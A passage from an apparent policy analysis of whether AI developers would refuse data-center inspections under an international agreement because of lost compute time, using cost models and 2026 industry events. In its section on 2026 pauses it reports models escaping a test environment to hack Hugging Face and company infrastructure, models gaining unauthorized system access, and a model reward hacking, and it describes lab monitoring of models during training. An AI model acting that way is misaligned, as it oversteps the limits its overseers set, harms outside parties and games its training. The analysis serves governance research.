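Weekly updates would keep the unlisted chips at the smaller site below the 3,800 or so H100s that a 30-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs, but a site as big as New Carlisle would need daily updates. Daily updates are realistic if the repair log and delivery records feed the list automatically. They would also record the nine or so replacements a day, which are few compared with the number of chips added as the site grows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking the updates by having both sides monitor the gates through which chips enter and leave, and says existing fences and cameras will probably be good enough.

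Operators open new sections in large steps, which the table simplifies into smooth growth. If they reported a new section only after opening it, inspectors could not use the testing period. AI operators could give much longer notice than the chemical treaty's five days, perhaps 60 days before they switch on a new hall, because they need months to arrange its power and order its racks.

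## Would firms in a race refuse inspection because of lost time?

Lost time is the decisive reason a firm refuses an inspection if the firm would have accepted the same inspection without the delay. Lost time is not decisive for a firm that dislikes losing a day but would turn inspectors away anyway to protect its secrets.

Governments sign treaties, so a company can't simply opt out of one. But it can in effect refuse inspection by lobbying its government not to sign, making inspectors get a warrant, or dragging out the talks on its facility agreement.

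### When lost time tips the decision

Let *B* be what refusing would cost the firm, such as fines, a closed site or lost public trust. Let *T* be the cost of the time it would lose by accepting, and *X* the cost of everything else, including exposed secrets. The firm accepts if *B* is at least *T* + *X*. Lost time is decisive when:

*X* ≤ *B* < *X* + *T*

At $3 per chip-hour, a 96-hour stop on 100,000 chips costs $28.8 million. Suppose the firm also expects $100 million of harm from inspectors seeing its methods. If refusing would cost it $150 million, it accepts inspection. If refusing would cost it $50 million, it would refuse even if the chips never stopped. Lost time changes the firm's decision only if refusing would cost between $100 million and $128.8 million. For a one-hour stop, which costs $300,000, the range is only $100 million to $100.3 million.

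A shorter stop is less likely to change a firm's decision, but lost time can change it even when it makes up a small part of the losses the firm fears from inspection. If refusing would cost the firm in this example $120 million, the $28.8 million of lost time pushes those losses above the cost of refusing, so the firm refuses, although secrets account for more than three-quarters of the total.

If refusing inspection meant closing the data center, a 100,000-chip site would lose about $2.6 billion worth of computing a year, and *B* would be so large that a few lost days would hardly matter. Lost time is more likely to decide whether a firm refuses when refusal has few consequences, as it would under a voluntary accord without penalties.

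### A firm's own delay and its rivals'

The direct cost of lost time depends on how many days the firm itself loses, because it pays for idle chips and finishes its model later. The competitive cost depends on how many more days it loses than its rivals. If *a* is the direct cost of a day and *c* is the cost of falling one day further behind, then:

*T* = *a* × (own lost days) + *c* × (own lost days − rivals' lost days)

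On 100,000 chips, *a* is $7.2 million. Nobody has published a figure for *c*, so the table uses an assumed value of $19 million a day. This is the extra revenue a company would earn if having the best model added 10 percent to revenue of $190 million a day, the level implied by reports about OpenAI.

| Firm's lost days | Rival's lost days | Direct cost | Competitive cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
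| 4 | 4 | $29 million | None | $29 million |
| 4 | 1 | $29 million | $57 million | $86 million |
| 4 | 0 | $29 million | $76 million | $105 million |
| 1 | 4 | $7 million | Gain of $57 million | Gain of $50 million |

A different guess for *c* would change the totals but not the pattern. If inspectors stop every competitor for four days, each company releases its next model four days late and the order of releases stays the same. If they stop a rival for longer than they stop a firm, the firm can gain on that rival and might even lobby for inspections.

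Equal delays don't cancel out completely, because every firm still pays for its idle chips and the same visit can disrupt one firm more than another. A 24-hour stop might interrupt one company in the middle of pretraining but come between runs at another, when there is little to interrupt.

The rules for choosing sites can also make the delays unequal. Suppose one firm trains on a single campus of 100,000 chips and another spreads as many over five equal sites. If inspectors close one site per firm for a day, the first firm loses all its computing that day and the second loses a fifth. Under a national cap on inspections like the chemical treaty's, most firms would lose nothing in a given year while a few lost several days. Fist and colleagues want any policy on AI development to avoid "systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs and countries", but an agreement that covered only volunteers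 would put the more cautious firms at a disadvantage.

Inspections do not slow rivals in countries outside the agreement. A firm inside the agreement therefore falls a full day behind those rivals for each day it loses to inspections, and the only way to reduce this delay is to shorten the interruptions.

A rival's secret training runs would hurt an honest firm more than any pause for inspection. If the agreement limits training and a rival secretly exceeds the limit, the honest firm falls behind because it complies, and it would fall just as far behind if inspections took no time. A firm that fears secret runs has reason to oppose the agreement or ask for stricter inspections of every firm, but it isn't objecting to lost time.

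### Seven weeks at the top

A delay hurts a firm more if leads are short. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reports an analysis by Epoch's Jaeho Lee. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

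If a rival launches a better model at random times, about once every seven weeks on average, a one-day delay has a 2 percent chance of letting that rival launch first. The chance rises to 8 percent for a four-day delay and 25 percent for a two-week delay.

Those figures probably overstate the risk to a company, because some models lose the lead to a newer model from the same developer. Globaia, a website that tracks Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes of lead between labs since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. If all 12 came between February 2024 and November 2026, a lab kept the lead for about 12 weeks on average, and a four-day delay would be 5 percent of that. Globaia's figures show the top score rising from 122 to 174 over the whole period, or about 0.04 points a day, so a four-day delay would amount to roughly 0.16 points.

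A day lost in training also needn't delay the release by a day. After training ends, a company still has to test the model and build safeguards, and some of that work can begin earlier. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against misuse, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If safeguards were going to hold up the launch anyway, a lost day of training might not have changed the date.

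A firm still has reason to worry about small delays, because it can't know in advance which one will matter. A lost day might have almost no effect unless it falls in the week before a rival's launch, when it might let the rival take the lead.

### Evidence that firms won't give up time

In a February 2026 update to its safety policy, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If a typical lead lasts seven weeks, few companies will often have a significant lead.

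The change is good evidence that Anthropic cares about being delayed relative to its rivals. It is weaker evidence about how the company would respond to inspections, because the old promise covered a pause with no fixed end. A company might refuse to stop for months while its rivals carry on, but still accept a 24-hour stop with a set restart date.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September 2026 that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Meta had accepted a delay that it chose and controlled, so a dislike of lost time doesn't explain his view, though a wish to control Meta's schedule might.

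Companies have given outside evaluators little time to test models before release. SecureBio had four business days to test Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, according to KPBS, and had already narrowed its assessment because time was short. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, says outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power, since no law requires them to allow more time.

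The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that the largest AI companies were pressing the British government to speed up its safety tests and to explain how long they would take. The models and the testing arrangements have changed a great deal since then.

AI companies still wanted to avoid delay in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that they were presenting outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely "without slowing its development". A company that promotes outside scrutiny to the public on those terms will find it harder to defend an inspection that stops its chips.

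The most explicit statement about lost time comes from OpenAI, which wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no amount in dollars or days. Still, OpenAI accepted the cost and delays to meet standards it had chosen itself.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026

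In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI discovered on July 20 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the service that ran code for its training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, restarting it on August 28. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

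Two weeks is more than three times as long as the longest routine inspection of a Schedule 2 chemical plant, and 29 percent of the median time at the top of Epoch's index.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic was the second leading lab to reveal a pause in training. Its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built software to detect and block such behavior. Most of the training had resumed by August 31.

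Anthropic had also given up time before those incidents. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, because the model had learned to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. The freeze kept staff from adding new tasks, but it may not have stopped training. That spring Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

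| Delay | Length | Share of seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection stop, Schedule 3 maximum | 1 day | 2% |
| Training that Anthropic discarded in February | 3 days | 6% |
| Inspection stop, Schedule 2 maximum | 4 days | 8% |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 29% |
| Anthropic's later delay in pretraining its next model | At least 6 weeks | At least 86% |

Some of the lost time may have set the companies back less than its length suggests, because they could use the chips for other work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for the week after August 7, when the company imposed extra restrictions on Astra. In reinforcement learning, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the amount it gave to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had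 used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent.

The chips stayed busy, but the new work may have been worth less to OpenAI than the work it replaced. The company also couldn't move work as easily after the July 20 shutdown, when the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. It would be free to redirect the chips if inspectors wanted a particular run to stop, but not if they needed the hall switched off.

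OpenAI has also accepted a permanent increase in computing. It now uses automated systems to monitor its models during reinforcement learning that involves tools, and estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the model activity being monitored, though the share varies widely. In Reflection's reinforcement learning run for Beam, about 80 percent of the hardware generated attempts, so the same monitoring would have added about 16 percent to the run's computing, equivalent to 4.5 days of a four-week run. That is slightly more than the time lost to a 96-hour stop, and it would recur in every run.

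OpenAI's monitoring can also stop work. If an alarm signals that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, or OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. False alarms from treaty equipment would worry a developer for the same reason, but foreign inspectors might be the ones judging them.

By November, the pauses had not obviously hurt either company. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Both models might have scored higher without the pauses, but nobody can observe that.

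### Why the pauses don't settle it

OpenAI and Anthropic chose these pauses themselves, including which runs to stop and when to restart them, so they could keep their most urgent work going. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products for customers. A company would have much less room to protect its schedule if inspectors had a fixed number of visits and the right to choose the dates.

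Both companies were also responding to incidents and had their own reasons to stop. Another breach could have set them back more than two weeks of training. But a compliant firm gains only the ability to prove its compliance from an inspection.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that lead the index, both lost weeks of work in the same summer, so neither lost as much ground to its main rival. OpenAI couldn't have counted on this at first, because it shut down its training service ten days before Anthropic disclosed its incidents on July 30. Since both leaders slowed down, the November ranking is weak evidence of what happens when only one stops.

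Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a good sign and argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet safety standards. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes her, market pressure will help determine how long such efforts last. A company can end its own pause when a competitor gets too close, but it can't end an inspection.

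The pauses show that leading firms can stay in the race after losing more time than an inspection would take. But no outsider was in charge of the pauses, so they don't show whether the firms would let outsiders in. The two companies' arrangements with independent evaluators are better evidence on that.

### What the companies bargained over instead

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish their main findings without Anthropic's editorial control. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk supported the idea within hours. Ough (2026) suggested in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the plan might last because it could keep legislators "off the labs' backs". A company that expected regulation would then gain something by accepting scrutiny, which raises *B*.

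These evaluators use very little of a company's computing power, and the company doesn't have to stop a training run for them. If lost time were the main obstacle, the talks should have been easy.

The reported disputes over independent reviews of AI companies were about information, not lost time. As recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the companies feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets or carry them to rivals. The proposed remedies included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone stationed at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text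 of reports.

The resulting agreements limit what evaluators can see and publish much more than how long they can stay. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of Anthropic's models. According to Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company withholds the designs because evaluators may also work for other firms, though it will generally try to share them after internal approval when the stakes justify it.

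OpenAI agreed to admit four organizations in November, including METR and Apollo Research. According to thezvi, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could work covertly against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

OpenAI gave SecureBio four business days before Astra's release and Apollo four months after it. The projects differ, and political pressure on the companies grew in between, but the gap is probably also partly due to when the testing falls in the schedule. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outsiders used to test the finished model shortly before launch, when each extra day could delay the release. Evaluators who work alongside the developers don't hold up a launch in the same way. A data-center inspection planned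 around existing restarts would be closer to Apollo's arrangement than to SecureBio's.

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, also took part in an investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI tolerated the extra days, and it removed nonpublic information from the report.

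### Secrets, security and legal exposure

Data-center inspectors would ask for some of the information these companies guard most closely. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. A balance of chip-hours is compute information, and a recomputation check needs a training run's code, data and checkpoints, which would reveal the model's design. Inspectors would therefore need information that Anthropic doesn't routinely show METR, the outside organization with the deepest access to the company. The inspectors might also come from a rival country.

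Security may be a separate and reasonable objection. In 2026 Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold its models, and set its clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Inspectors would want more people in the halls and devices that record traffic, which would partly work against such measures. A developer could object to this even if it had nothing to hide and the inspections took no time.

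Lawyers may also object to inspections. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the published account. Inspectors' reports could reach regulators, courts and investors. Reuters noted that the AI companies may soon go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, so a finding of a violation could be very expensive for them.

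Before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, chemical companies also worried more about protecting their secrets than about disruption. The main difference is that they weren't in a race where a lead lasted seven weeks, so AI companies have a stronger reason to care about lost time.

### When a firm blames downtime

A company that objects to inspections for other reasons might still publicly cite downtime. The cost of idle chips is obvious, and customers and politicians can understand a missed deadline. Saying that inspectors might see too much is riskier, because people may ask what the company is hiding. A company hiding a forbidden run would also find downtime a convenient excuse.

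Governments could find out more by changing the terms and seeing whether the firm's answer changes.

| Offer | If lost time is the main objection | If secrets or security are |
|---|---|---|
| Open servers only during restarts that would happen anyway | The firm should accept | The firm will probably still refuse |
| Inspect its rivals for the same number of days | The firm should be more willing | Little change |
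| Pay for lost chip-hours | Helps with the direct cost only | Little change |
| Bar inspectors from working for rivals, and escort them | Little change | The firm should be more willing |
| Let the firm choose between a four-hour stop to count chips and a full reading of its training records | It should choose the records | It should choose the stop |

The most useful of these offers lets the firm choose between stopping its run and opening its records, because it can't refuse inspection under either option. Reading records reveals a great deal about the training run without stopping any chips, while opening drained or stopped servers takes longer and reveals much less.

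Firms' answers could still mislead. A firm may reject an inspection that would cause no delay because it expects inspectors to ask for more the following year. It may also accept payment for its lost hours and then find another reason to put off the inspection. When one company owns the chips and another trains on them, they may sincerely give different reasons, because the cloud provider worries about service credits and access to its data halls, while the developer worries about its model.

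### Where lost time could still decide

Firms in a race are unlikely to refuse a routine inspection because of lost time if it comes with notice, lasts a day or less and applies to all the main competitors. In 2026, the leading American developers voluntarily accepted much longer delays, and they argued with evaluators about secrets even when no chips had to stop.

Some of the other measures would take much longer. Fitting network taps during a full shutdown could take six days, and closing the site after every false alarm could take up more than a month of a 90-day run. A 90-day wait for inspectors to approve a new rack design is nearly twice as long as the median top model keeps its lead. A firm might well accept visits and records but refuse these measures because of the lost time alone.

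Whether lost time would lead a firm to refuse inspection would depend largely on who else had to wait. In August Anthropic called on AI companies to soon find a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate their pace. A company that wants coordinated pacing can tolerate a long delay if its competitors share it. Most of these companies buy the same racks from Nvidia, so slow approval of a new Nvidia design would delay them all. Google designs its own chips and racks, so it could keep expanding while the others waited, or fall behind while inspectors studied only its design.
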